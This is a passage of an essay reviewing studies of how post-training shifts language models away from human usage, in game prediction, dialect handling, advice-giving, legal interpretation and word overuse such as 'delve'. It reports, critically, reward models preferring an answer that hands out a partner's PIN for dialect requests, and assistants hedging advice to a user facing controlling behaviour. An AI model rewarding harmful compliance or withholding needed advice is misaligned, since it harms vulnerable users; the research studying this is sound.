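
| Setting | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, several rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation, several rounds | 25 | 1 |
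| Matrix games, ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games, one round | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons with post-trained models in games of several rounds. The prompt format does not explain this, since base models still won about five to one when both models received plain text and when both received the chat format that only the post-trained model had learned. They also still won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do. Their lead grew with model size.

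But post-trained models won on the simpler tests, by 4.1 to 1 in the one-round games and 2.2 to 1 on the lotteries. This rules out the simplest explanation for their losses elsewhere, that post-training makes a model worse at everything.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely people follow game theory. In the one-round games, people's choices correlated fairly well (0.62) with the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with that solution, compared with 0.28 for the base models. Over several rounds, people return favours and take revenge, and the equilibrium predicts their choices less well. Post-trained models would then predict people well only where people follow the theory. Bergenholtz noted that prescriptive dictionaries likewise match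 ordinary usage only partly.

This explanation conflates two norms, the raters' preferences and the game's equilibrium. The raters in post-training presumably like cooperative and fair answers, while the equilibrium of a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma is to betray the other player. Shapira and colleagues attribute the loss to the raters' preferences, but they measured closeness to equilibrium, and only in the one-round games.

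Another possible explanation doesn't involve norms. A transcript of several rounds contains the player's earlier moves, and base models may be better at continuing a pattern in a text. The results by round fit both explanations. In the first round, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, but their leads in negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23) were small enough to be chance. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion. A game in which people have a long history together but still play as the textbook predicts would help separate the two explanations.

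### Predicting answers in psychology experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one transcript, a participant judges whether strings such as *bunkpunk* and *seaplane* are English words, and answers that *seaplane* is not. A model that predicts people well has to assign some probability to that mistake.

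Binz and colleagues scored models on each human response with the loss that pretraining minimises. They expressed the gap between a post-trained model and its base model as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect.

The average losses were smaller. Training models to follow instructions reduced their fit to human behaviour by 0.11, training them to reason step by step reduced it by 0.14, and extending them to images reduced it by 0.07. But the base model did better in almost every direct comparison, across three model families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) and a range of sizes.

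The gap has also grown among Qwen models trained to follow instructions, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so post-training now loses more of a larger gain. Whether other developers' models show the same trend is unknown.

Greater certainty cannot be the whole cause of this loss. If post-training only made models more certain, as lowering the temperature does, their probabilities would be too extreme, but their most likely answer would match the participant's at least as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often.

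The loss appeared in every kind of experiment and was largest in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, and in reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that the loss is large in psycholinguistics because base models are models of human language, and in reasoning because people use shortcuts, which training for correct answers overwrites in the model. This is plausible, though they did not test it.

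Post-trained models lost ground everywhere in this study, although they had won on lotteries in the other one. The difference may lie in the transcripts. Psych-201 records whole sessions, so nearly every response comes after earlier ones by the same person. Shapira and colleagues instead presented each lottery alone and compared the prediction with the share of people who chose it. If that is the reason, both studies suggest that post-trained models are weak at predicting a particular person's choices through a sequence.

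Describing the person to the model did not reverse this loss. When Binz and colleagues added facts such as age, nationality and education to the prompt, the fit changed by no more than 0.02 in either direction for both base and post-trained models.

Training on a different target did help. Centaur is a language model that researchers had trained further on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks absent from its training, it fitted people better, with an average *d* of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. Further training therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at modeling people. Centaur's training rewarded it for predicting what participants did, including their mistakes, so it was still training in description, on a new corpus. No one has shown that the same model can also be a good assistant, and Binz and colleagues name that combination as a goal for future work.

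### Prose that sounds like an assistant

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison for writing. The study had base and post-trained models continue the openings of human-written texts in five genres, from news articles to fiction, and kept only continuations within 20 per cent of the length of the human original.

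For each word in a text, the first measure finds the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a large collection of public writing from before 2023. It then averages the lengths of these runs. A four-word text that appears whole in the collection scores (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 4, or 2.5. In all five genres, continuations written by people scored highest, followed by those from base models and then those from post-trained models. The difference was weakest for opinion pieces.

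Both models in a pair started from the same opening, so the gap between their scores shows that post-training moves a model away from wording that people have already published. A low score is not a fault in itself, since a writer who avoids stock phrases will get one, and a base model can score high by repeating clichés or memorised passages.

The second measure was how often AI-text detectors flagged the continuations. Pangram, the most accurate detector in the study, flagged 98.5 per cent of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2 per cent of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5 and 2.9 per cent. Only one detector did not show this pattern, and it was also unreliable on human text.

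The low detection rate means that detectors are picking up a manner that post-training adds, including overused words, but it doesn't mean that readers would take the base model's writing for a person's. Companies build detectors to catch text from assistants, so a detector may miss a base model's writing because its training data included little of it.

### Replies to non-standard English

Assistants keep much of this manner whoever they are talking to. Smith and colleagues summarise an earlier study of ChatGPT's replies to people writing in eight non-standard varieties of English. The replies contained at least 84 per cent fewer features of the user's variety than the users' messages did, and over 96 per cent fewer for Jamaican, Singaporean, Scottish and African American English. Native speakers also judged the replies 12 per cent more condescending and 22 per cent more demeaning than replies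 to standard English.

That study used models that are now old, and it had no base model to compare them with. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the change stage by stage in ten series of open models whose developers had published every step from base model to assistant. They wrote 287 requests and produced versions of each in several varieties. In one request, the user mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies", where the standard version has "keeps". The researchers measured how much a model's replies to the two versions differed, ignoring phrases copied from the request. A score of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they didn't differ at all.

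The base version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.171 for matching British spelling. The score fell to 0.120 after training on example answers and to 0.058 after training on comparisons. Training on comparisons made models match informal style less in all ten series and British spelling less in nine, but models still answered formal requests formally.

The same base model, however, produced little African American English even before post-training. It scored only 0.022 for the variety even when it simply continued the user's text, and close to zero after training on example answers. The base model already matched prestigious varieties more than stigmatised ones. Post-training lowered the scores but did not create that order, as one would expect if the selection of text had already left African American English scarce.

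OLMo 2 could still write African American English after post-training. When Kou and colleagues asked it to reply in the user's variety, it used features of African American English at 57 per cent of their rate in authentic text, compared with about 1 per cent when they didn't ask. These rates don't measure how natural the text sounds. Ugwuanyi recounts an experiment in which a linguist asked ChatGPT for an academic abstract in Nigerian English and got an exaggerated version that borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, a different variety.

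Kou and colleagues also tested five publicly released chatbots. They too hardly ever answered in African American English, but they answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin, with scores from 0.116 to 0.502. Post-training therefore does not have to make a model always reply in standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used real tweets instead of rewritten requests, and all six of its open models favoured standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English. Grammar triggered this preference most strongly.

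Post-training shifts models further from British English, even though nobody regards it as an error. Nayeem and Rafiei examined 21 public datasets for post-training and found that 76 per cent of the forms that differ between British and American English were American. They also compared five base models with their post-trained versions. All ten models predicted British forms less well than American ones in otherwise identical sentences, and the gap was wider after post-training in every pair. If raters had been indifferent between *gray* and *grey*, post-training would have left the balance unchanged, so the data probably wasn't neutral. Comparing finished models can't show which part of the training was responsible.

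Asking a model for British English only partly reduces its use of American English. On encyclopedic questions, Nayeem and Rafiei's classifier labelled 79 per cent of GPT-4o's answers American by default and 45 per cent when the prompt specified British English. For StableLM 2, which comes from a British company, the share fell from 74 to 70 per cent. The classifier is wrong about 7 per cent of the time, which is too rarely to account for the answers still labelled American.

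### How reward models score dialect

A reward model that gives a dialect lower scores would teach the assistant to avoid it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. It then used rules to convert the requests and answers into African American English and tested the models again. All 17 picked the better answer less often in African American English, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One request was for a partner's iPhone PIN. When the question was in mainstream English, one reward model scored the refusal higher, but when the question left out the verb *is*, it scored the answer that supplied a PIN higher.

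The reward models also scored the mainstream English version of an answer above the African American English version, even when the request was in African American English. For those requests, the effect sizes ranged from 0.34 to 0.85, far larger than those in Psych-201.

Some of this may be a penalty for awkward writing. Speakers of the variety had earlier rated the output of one set of the rewriting rules about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues therefore also tested the reward models on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Nine models scored the African American version higher, six scored the mainstream one higher, and two showed no significant difference. But most of those texts were tweets with no request attached, which reward models rarely score, so neither test is conclusive.

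A newer study, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), seems at first to contradict the finding. It gave ten reward models the same correct answer to a question written in either standard or African American English, and found no uniform penalty for the latter. Scores were higher for the standard version on problems about algorithms and for the African American version on logic and planning, but all the effects were small.

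Yang varied the question and kept the answer fixed, while Mire and colleagues also varied the answer. The difference matters because post-training compares answers to the same request. If a reward model scores every answer to a question in dialect half a point lower, the half point cancels out and the assistant learns nothing from it. The assistant's language changes when the reward model scores one way of answering above another, and Mire and colleagues found such a preference, at least in rewritten text.

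Many developers of open models skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. To see what this step had favoured, Kou and colleagues took two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and measured how the training had changed the probability of each. After they adjusted for how likely the replies had been beforehand, the step favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten series. The average difference was 0.02 nats per token, which is tiny for a single word but adds up to one nat, or a factor of about 2.7, over a reply of 50 tokens.

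So assistants that give everyone the same standard English may still have learned to treat users differently. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about their replies. Kou and colleagues chose this test after registering their plans, and their registered analysis gave a clear result for only two of the ten series. They also compared spelling in some varieties with grammar and vocabulary in others, so the training may have favoured spelling over grammar rather than prestigious varieties over stigmatised ones.

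Part of the disadvantage is already present in base models, before any reward model is used. Yang found that nine base models had a loss about 0.56 nats per token higher on African American English than on standard English with the same meaning, so on average they gave the actual next token only 57 per cent as much probability. Post-training does not reliably remove what a base model has learned about speakers. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which human feedback failed to reduce covert prejudice, where a model attributes worse traits to the writer of a text in African American English without being told the dialect.

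### A default without a label

An assistant that always writes *regardless* gives no sign that there was a choice. Smith and colleagues argue that because people tend to trust automated systems too much, users may conclude that the variety the system always uses is the correct one. They compare this to American schools, where teaching only in the standard variety has affected how Black students who speak African American English see themselves.

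If questions in the standard variety get better answers, speakers of other varieties also have a practical reason to switch to it before they type. Yang found that models' accuracy on reasoning problems was about 3 percentage points lower when the problem was in African American English.

Smith and colleagues' claim that assistants answer in the standard variety without saying why is well supported. Their claim that users will come to think less of their own English as a result is still a prediction. They cite no study that followed users over months to test it, and users also hear plenty of other English. The prediction is still believable, because dictionary readers have found rulings where the editor had made none, as Murray's correspondent did with *advertisemental*.

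Ugwuanyi makes a similar argument about the raters. Developers tell them to reward correctness and consistency, and by following those instructions the raters may come to accept the system's idea of good English, even where it excludes their own English. This argument is also not backed by measurement, but it would explain how a norm could enter the ratings without anyone stating it.

### Advice that stops short of a verdict

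Communities have norms about conduct as well as wording, and some state them bluntly. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, April 2026) took 11,565 posts from the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice and compared four assistants' replies to each with the comment that the forum's members had voted highest. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to "Start making an exit plan." GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

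Van Nuenen used word lists to score how far each piece of advice leaned towards leaving the relationship. He also picked out 153 posts on which at least 70 per cent of the forum's comments leaned towards leaving.

| Source of advice | All posts | High-consensus posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
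| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

He concludes that the assistants hold back most where the forum's commenters are most certain. The gap is wider on these posts in absolute terms, but the assistants were also firmer on them, and their average stayed at about half the forum's score in both columns. The selection also exaggerates the gap, since a post qualified only if commenters were urging the writer to leave.

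His result on 891 of the posts is harder to dismiss. All four models had classified the problem in these posts as some kind of harm when asked to sort them by topic, yet their advice scored only 0.39, against 0.64 for the forum. The models also used terms like "red flags" about as often as the commenters did. They could evidently recognise the problem in the forum's own terms, but their advice left out what followed from it.

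In a dictionary, this would be a usage label without a recommendation. It also complicates the idea that post-training prescribes. If post-training is the cause, developers have imposed a norm on the assistant against telling people what to do. The user gets less prescription than they would have from the forum.

Post-training is only one possible cause. Van Nuenen tested no base models, and he says the averaging of many sources in the training data and the general design of assistants could also be responsible. Asking the models to answer as a commenter on the forum closed 38 per cent of the gap in advice to leave, so they could be blunter than they were by default. All four were cheap models, chosen partly to limit the cost of generating so many replies.

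The forum isn't a standard for good advice either, as van Nuenen stresses. Its voting system rewards certainty, and its members hear one side of the story and don't face the consequences of their advice. An assistant that talks to millions of people has reasons to be more careful than a stranger on Reddit. That caution is worrying when it leads the assistant to merely suggest better communication to someone in danger.

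### What users want from an assistant

Most people don't want an assistant to answer like an average English speaker. Someone who asks whether *seaplane* is a word wants to hear that it is, even if a participant in Psych-201 answered that it isn't. Some of what post-training removes in reasoning tasks is this kind of error. Few users would miss a base model's readiness to join in a thread of insults, either. The three experiments at the start of this section measured what post-training loses but not how much abuse and error it removes, so they can't show that the losses outweigh the benefits.

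Speakers of a non-standard variety don't necessarily want a machine to use it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their variety as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. That is understandable, since people use a variety partly to show that they belong to the same group, and a company's software is not part of that group. Smith and colleagues add that imitation can turn into stereotype or appropriation, and they see no single correct behaviour for a model. They also report the traditional argument that a standard helps people from different places understand one another, but object that the benefits have never been shared equally.

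Kou and colleagues tried to train a small model to match how its users write. When they simply rewarded replies in dialect, the model's Singlish had about 2.6 times as many of the trained features as the user's, and the model also used dialect in replies to people who had written standard English. A more careful set of comparisons largely stopped both problems, but the model still missed three of the five targets they had set in advance, and the method barely worked on a second model. Letting users ask for a variety seems safer for now than having the assistant guess.

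But this defence covers only how an assistant writes. It doesn't justify understanding some users less well than others, giving speakers of African American English less accurate answers, or using a reward model that hands out a PIN.

The defence also fails when the user does want an average speaker. Researchers now use language models as stand-ins for voters, customers and experimental subjects, and they usually choose post-trained models because these are easier to use. Shapira and colleagues advise such researchers to use base models for anything that involves repeated interaction, but they can do so only if the developer has released the base model. All 120 of the pairs in the study came from developers who publish their models' weights, because Shapira and colleagues had no access to base versions of closed models.

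## Model output as evidence of how people use words

Like social scientists, some judges have used post-trained models as stand-ins for ordinary speakers. They have asked chatbots what a disputed word means, a question they used to answer with a dictionary. Model output also enters the record of usage even when nobody seeks it as evidence, because people publish text that models wrote and later corpora include it.

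### The trampoline case

American courts often read a statute or contract according to its ordinary meaning, which is what the text would convey to an ordinary reader. According to *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), most judges and scholars who favour this test treat it as partly a factual question about language. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful method. Judges seldom have such a poll, so they rely on their own sense of the language, dictionaries and sometimes corpus searches.

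*Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024) brought chatbots into the debate over how people use words. James Snell had sunk a trampoline into a family's back yard, with a block wall around the pit and a wooden cap on top. A girl allegedly hit her face on the wood, and Snell wanted his insurer to cover the claim. His policy covered "landscaping", but the insurer denied that the trampoline work qualified.

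Judge Kevin Newsom, who sat on the appeal, consulted dictionaries and then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Its response defined landscaping as altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes. He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and the response was that it could be. Google's chatbot gave a more equivocal response to the second question.

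None of this decided the case, because Newsom was writing a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. The majority relied on Snell's insurance application, where Snell had said he did no work on playground equipment. The concurrence is also more tentative than the title under which the legal website EDRM republished it, *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024). Newsom asked only that judges "consider" whether models "might" help, and repeated both words for emphasis.

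Newsom's main reason was the size and variety of the training data, which he described as running from Hemingway novels to "gossip rags and comment threads". Trench's case for reading all books was similar. Newsom also thought that a chatbot, like a dictionary, was best used to learn how people understand a word, not to apply it to the facts of a dispute. But his second question, about the trampoline, asked the chatbot to apply the word to the facts.

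Later that year Newsom tried again in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the sentencing rules increase the penalty if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase means. Most of the 30 answers mentioned physical force, a barrier or a device, which might not cover a gun pointed across a counter. The court followed its earlier decisions and held that the cashier had been restrained. Newsom agreed that those decisions bound him, but he became more confident that models could help alongside the traditional tools of interpretation.

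Judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have also used chatbots to interpret law, according to Waldon and colleagues. The practice remains unsettled in the United States, where *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (Colorado Lawyer, August 2026) still treats it as an open question whether courts can use models for this purpose. Scher (2026) argues that a judge who relies on one may be breaking the rule against *ex parte* communication, which means discussing a case without the parties present. Judges also consult dictionaries without the parties present, but the parties can turn to the same page, whereas they can't easily reproduce a chat.

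### What goes into a chatbot's answer

Waldon and colleagues object that Newsom's argument from the training data applies at best to pretraining, but the chatbot he consulted had also been through post-training. Post-training text was never meant to be a sample of everyday English, and some of it contains poor judgments about language. In one public dataset, a model asked for rhymes for "flung" offered *ring*, *wing*, *king* and *stung*. Raters gave the answer 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 out of 4 for correctness, although only *stung* rhymes.

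That example shows that bad judgments get into the data, but not how much they affect an answer about "landscaping". Waldon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure this. They cite a comparison by the law professor Jonathan Choi, who found that the effect of post-training on such answers varied with the question and the model.

The output also depends on the prompt, and the user sees only part of the prompt. A chatbot's operator adds hidden instructions, and some products carry over material from earlier conversations. Answers also vary by chance. When Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times, they got a plain yes 68 times, an answer that it could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense 18 times, and a conditional yes 14 times. When they told ChatGPT that its answer was wrong, it changed the answer.

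All 100 draws came from one model, so the 68 on Snell's side don't show that 68 per cent of speakers would agree with Snell. How much the draws vary depends on the temperature setting and on how far post-training has narrowed the model's answers, and neither is related to how much people disagree about trampolines.

The most serious objection is that a model asked what a word means has learned to answer partly from dictionary entries, textbooks and forum posts, which mention the word to discuss it rather than use it. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, conclude that a model's answers probably draw more on what people say about language than on how they use it. These answers can even conflict with the model's own probabilities. In experiments by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, cited by Waldon and colleagues, models generally gave grammatical sentences a higher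 probability than ungrammatical ones, but when asked whether a sentence was good English, they could give an answer inconsistent with those probabilities.

If this is right, Newsom may have consulted many dictionaries after all, mixed with forum posts, without being able to tell which ones. That would explain why the answer seemed so sensible to him, and it would make the answer a poor independent check on the dictionaries he had already read.

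A 2023 test by the lexicographer Robert Lew fits this account. He had ChatGPT write entries for a set of English verbs in the style of COBUILD, a dictionary for learners. Expert judges rated its definitions about as highly as the published ones, but its example sentences lower. A model is trained on a great many definitions, so it can write a good one. But a dictionary example also shows that somebody used the word that way, and an invented sentence can't do that, however natural it sounds.

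### Models against a poll of speakers

Something like Roberts's poll exists for insurance disputes. In an earlier study, more than 1,300 Americans read short stories about claims, 138 in all, and answered whether the policy covered the loss. Purushothama and colleagues gave the same stories to 15 models and worded the question in nine ways. Some changes were slight, such as "no or yes" for "yes or no", while others added a negation or asked whether the model disagreed with a statement.

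The models were very inconsistent. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and story produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. Three models gave the same verdict for every story when asked the plain question. GPT-4 was steadier, giving the same verdict under at least eight wordings for 68 of the 138 stories.

These results partly reflect a harsh test. One wording asks whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, which would confuse people too. But when Purushothama and colleagues excluded the four wordings that most often produced an answer different from the rest, the models were still unanimous only a third of the time. A lawyer could therefore keep rewording the question until a model gave the answer they wanted.

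GPT-4's probabilities under the plain question explained 60 per cent of the variation in people's answers. With the cutoff that best fitted those answers, it matched the majority on 83 per cent of the stories, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". One of its worst misses was a story in which an artist filled a bathtub with paint and the tub cracked. GPT-4 gave a high probability to the damage being covered as "escape of water", while only 17 per cent of people said it was.

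Whether 83 per cent is good enough depends on the alternative. Judges tend to overestimate how many people share their reading of a text, and they can choose which dictionary to use. Purushothama and colleagues report a study by Martínez in which GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78 per cent of questions from decided cases. Martínez concluded that models match laypeople's readings at least as well as courts do. This favours Newsom, but it supports using a model as a rough forecast of a survey, and running the survey itself would cost little compared with a lawsuit.

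These models are also old. In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned step by step, but its answers still didn't correlate well with people's judgments. Better reasoning may therefore make models' answers consistent before it makes them match speakers' judgments.

### Would a base model be a better witness?

If post-training distorts the evidence, the obvious remedy is to use the base model's probabilities instead. Purushothama and colleagues tested both base and post-trained models. The table gives the share of variation in people's answers that each model explained under its most favourable wording.

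| Model and size (parameters) | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Only the Gemma base model beat its post-trained version. This fits the experiments with games, where post-trained models did better on one-off questions. But the comparison isn't a fair test of the remedy, because every model had to answer a question, which is what post-training teaches, and the answer was still a statement about a word.

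A fairer test would measure how readily a base model uses the word in ordinary sentences, but the probabilities would still need a baseline. Suppose that after "landscaping work such as installing a", a base model gives *patio* a probability of 2 per cent and *trampoline* 0.02 per cent. This would count against Snell only if the gap were smaller in a similar phrase without *landscaping*. If the figures after "work in the yard such as installing a" are 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent, *trampoline* is a hundred times less likely than *patio* in both contexts, and the comparison provides no evidence about the word *landscaping*.

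A model's probability also can't be traced to a particular writer, as a lexicographer's citation can. A quotation in the Oxford dictionary comes with an author, a work and a date, so a reader can check whether *landscaping* came from a contractor's advertisement or an insurer's manual, and whether the writer was in Alabama or Scotland. Snell's case needed evidence about people in his part of the world who might read such a policy. A base model's probability combines the usage of all these writers. Adding "Alabama, 2020" to the prompt produces the model's guess at what such a writer would say, not a quotation from a real writer that a reader could check.

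If a model's training corpus is open, a researcher can search it and read the sentences directly. The researcher can also see who the speakers were, at least where the web page identifies them, so there is little reason to ask the model. Waldon and colleagues think chatbots are better used to suggest arguments about meaning that a judge has overlooked. The judge can check each argument, so its source doesn't matter.

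### How "delve" became common

Going back to the citations helps only if people wrote them. Medical abstracts show how quickly that can become uncertain. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. These are some of their rates per million words, with 2024 running only to early May:

| Word | 2020 | 2024 |
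|---|---|---|
| *delves* | 0.21 | 14.38 |
| *delve* | 0.58 | 8.50 |
| *underscores* | 4.50 | 45.19 |
| *intricate* | 6.22 | 44.22 |

A steep rise in a word's use isn't enough to show that a model caused it, since *omicron* rose as well. Juzek and Ward excluded words whose rise had an obvious explanation in science or world events until they had 50 unexplained ones. They then had ChatGPT write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones and compared them with the originals. ChatGPT significantly overused 21 of the 50 words, including *delve*.

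Pretraining is an unlikely source of the habit because the words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific papers than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Journalists had suggested that *delve* came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria, but Juzek and Ward found no variety in the International Corpus of English where the 21 words were especially common. This is limited evidence because most varieties in that corpus have only about a million words, so a word that people use a few times per million would appear only a few times in each.

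### Do raters like the word?

The suspected cause is then post-training, particularly the preferences of the people who compare answers. Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts, one with several of the overused words and one without. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but abstracts with *delve* in the first sentence did significantly worse than the ones they were paired with.

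This seems to show that the raters were not responsible, but the experiment may have come too late to tell. By 2024 people were mocking *delve* online as a sign of machine writing. The participants may have known this, but the raters who trained the first ChatGPT in 2022 could not have. Juzek and Ward also point out that forcing ChatGPT to include the listed words made some of the abstracts worse in other ways.

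In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had a small Llama base model and its post-trained version continue the same 9,853 abstracts. The post-trained model used *underscore* 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model. The largest proportional increase was for *nuanced*, from 0.6 to 51.4 per million, but the base model wrote that word only about once, so the ratio is unreliable. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors had.

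Juzek and Ward then generated hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts and chose 30 pairs of versions similar in length, one with many of these words and one with few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that developers often hire. After removing careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4 per cent of the time.

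In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference that small amounts to a reward gap of about 0.10. By the formula for post-training, this gap would multiply the odds of the preferred version by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 120 at β = 0.02. These factors apply to whole abstracts that differ in many words, so they are weak evidence about any single word, but they show how post-training could turn a preference that no rater would notice into a conspicuous habit.

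However, the experiment did not test *delve*. Because of the backlash, Juzek and Ward had removed every version containing any of the 21 notorious words. So there is direct evidence that raters slightly favour this kind of vocabulary, but not that they ever favoured *delve* itself. It is also unclear why raters favour such words. They may like them, or they may be skimming unfamiliar text and taking an impressive word as a sign of quality.

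### Human, base and post-trained text side by side

A larger comparison shows which habits appear only after pretraining. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, gave the first halves of 42,000 abstracts to six pairs of models and compared the continuations with the real second halves. All the abstracts dated from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT. For each word, they measured the share of 50-word samples that contained it, then calculated

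shift = min(P − H, P − B) − max(0, B − H)

where H, B and P are the shares in human, base and post-trained text. If a word appears in 10 per cent of human samples, 12 per cent of base samples and 20 per cent of post-trained samples, the shift is 8 − 2, or 6 percentage points. The subtraction keeps post-training from getting the blame for a habit the base model already had.

In the results, post-trained models overused *furthermore* by 7.7 points compared with people, and 7.5 of those points appeared after pretraining. They overused *suggest* by 9.3 points, but the base models already overused it by 9.6. Some of that excess may come from running the models at a temperature of 0.

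Juzek and colleagues found that post-trained models were closer overall to human usage than base models in five of six model families. When they counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the base models were closer in four of the six. Complaints about assistants' vocabulary are therefore fair for the words readers notice, but not for the language as a whole.

The measure gives most weight to common words, so *delve* is not near the top of the lists. It also treats post-training as one step. Juzek and colleagues attribute the shifts to learning from preferences, but their post-trained models had also learned from example answers, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The evidence is even weaker for patterns longer than a word. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that raters are the reason models so often use emphatic correction, in which a writer denies one thing in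 order to assert another, but it acknowledges that it inferred this from the research on single words and had no base models for comparison.

### From abstracts to speech

Researchers estimate how much of the scientific literature models have processed by measuring its "excess vocabulary". They project a word's frequency from earlier years and count whatever exceeds the projection, much as excess deaths are counted in a pandemic. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues introduced the method for abstracts and estimated that models had processed at least a tenth of those published in 2024. Juzek and colleagues found that the models they tested overused 240 of the 291 words on the Kobak group's list. That list came from published abstracts, while Juzek and colleagues drew theirs from models' continuations of older abstracts, so the overlap is good support for a link between the excess words and models.

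Nobody watched these abstracts being written, so attributing the rise of these words to language models is still an inference. Juzek and colleagues call the usual attribution plausible but an assumption. Almost all of the 21 words in the 2024 study were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may have sped up a change that people had begun. The size and timing of the jump in *delves* are hard to explain without models. But in any one abstract, the word could have come from a model, an author who asked a model to polish a draft, or an author who had read *delves* in many other abstracts.

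The last possibility would mean that people have taken up the word themselves, and the natural place to check is their speech. Juzek and colleagues cite two studies, by Yakura and colleagues and by Anderson and colleagues, that found words associated with AI becoming more common in unscripted speech. They consider the cause unsettled. Chatbots are a plausible influence, because laboratory studies have found that people tend to repeat words they have just heard, including from computers. But a speaker may also have picked up the word from colleagues, or be reciting phrases from a paper that a model helped to write. To show that chatbots caused the change, researchers would need to know which speakers had used them and how those people talked before.

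### The next corpus

A crawler will collect the abstracts whether people or models wrote them. Waldon and colleagues warn that even base models now train on earlier models' output. They base this on how developers build corpora and do not measure how much more common *delve* becomes from one generation of models to the next. Quality filters could strengthen this effect, since the examples of good text for Olmo 3's filter include conversations with ChatGPT. Raters could weaken it, since many have learned to dislike the word.

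Wordfreq is a free, widely used database of word frequencies in some 40 languages, drawn from sources such as web pages, subtitles, Wikipedia and social media. In September 2024 its maintainer, Robyn Speer, announced that it would no longer be updated, so its data stops at 2021. Speer said the web now contained too much generated text, and doubted that anyone had reliable information about how people had used language since 2021. Spam had always been a nuisance, but it was usually recognisable, whereas model output looks like writing that somebody meant. Speer gave *delve* as an example of a word that models overuse. Other reasons were that Twitter and Reddit had begun charging for their data, and that Speer no longer wanted to work in a field so close to generative AI.

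Machine text does more harm to counts like these than to citations. A scientist who signs an abstract containing *delves* has at least accepted the word, so an editor can still quote the sentence, with a name and a date, as evidence that a researcher was willing to publish it. But counting occurrences assumes that a writer chose each one. When the editors of *The Danish Internet Dictionary* counted occurrences to defend *bevislig*, they could assume that people had typed nearly all of them. The same search today would include pages written by models, which tend to use whichever spelling was already more common.

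## Who decides the norms

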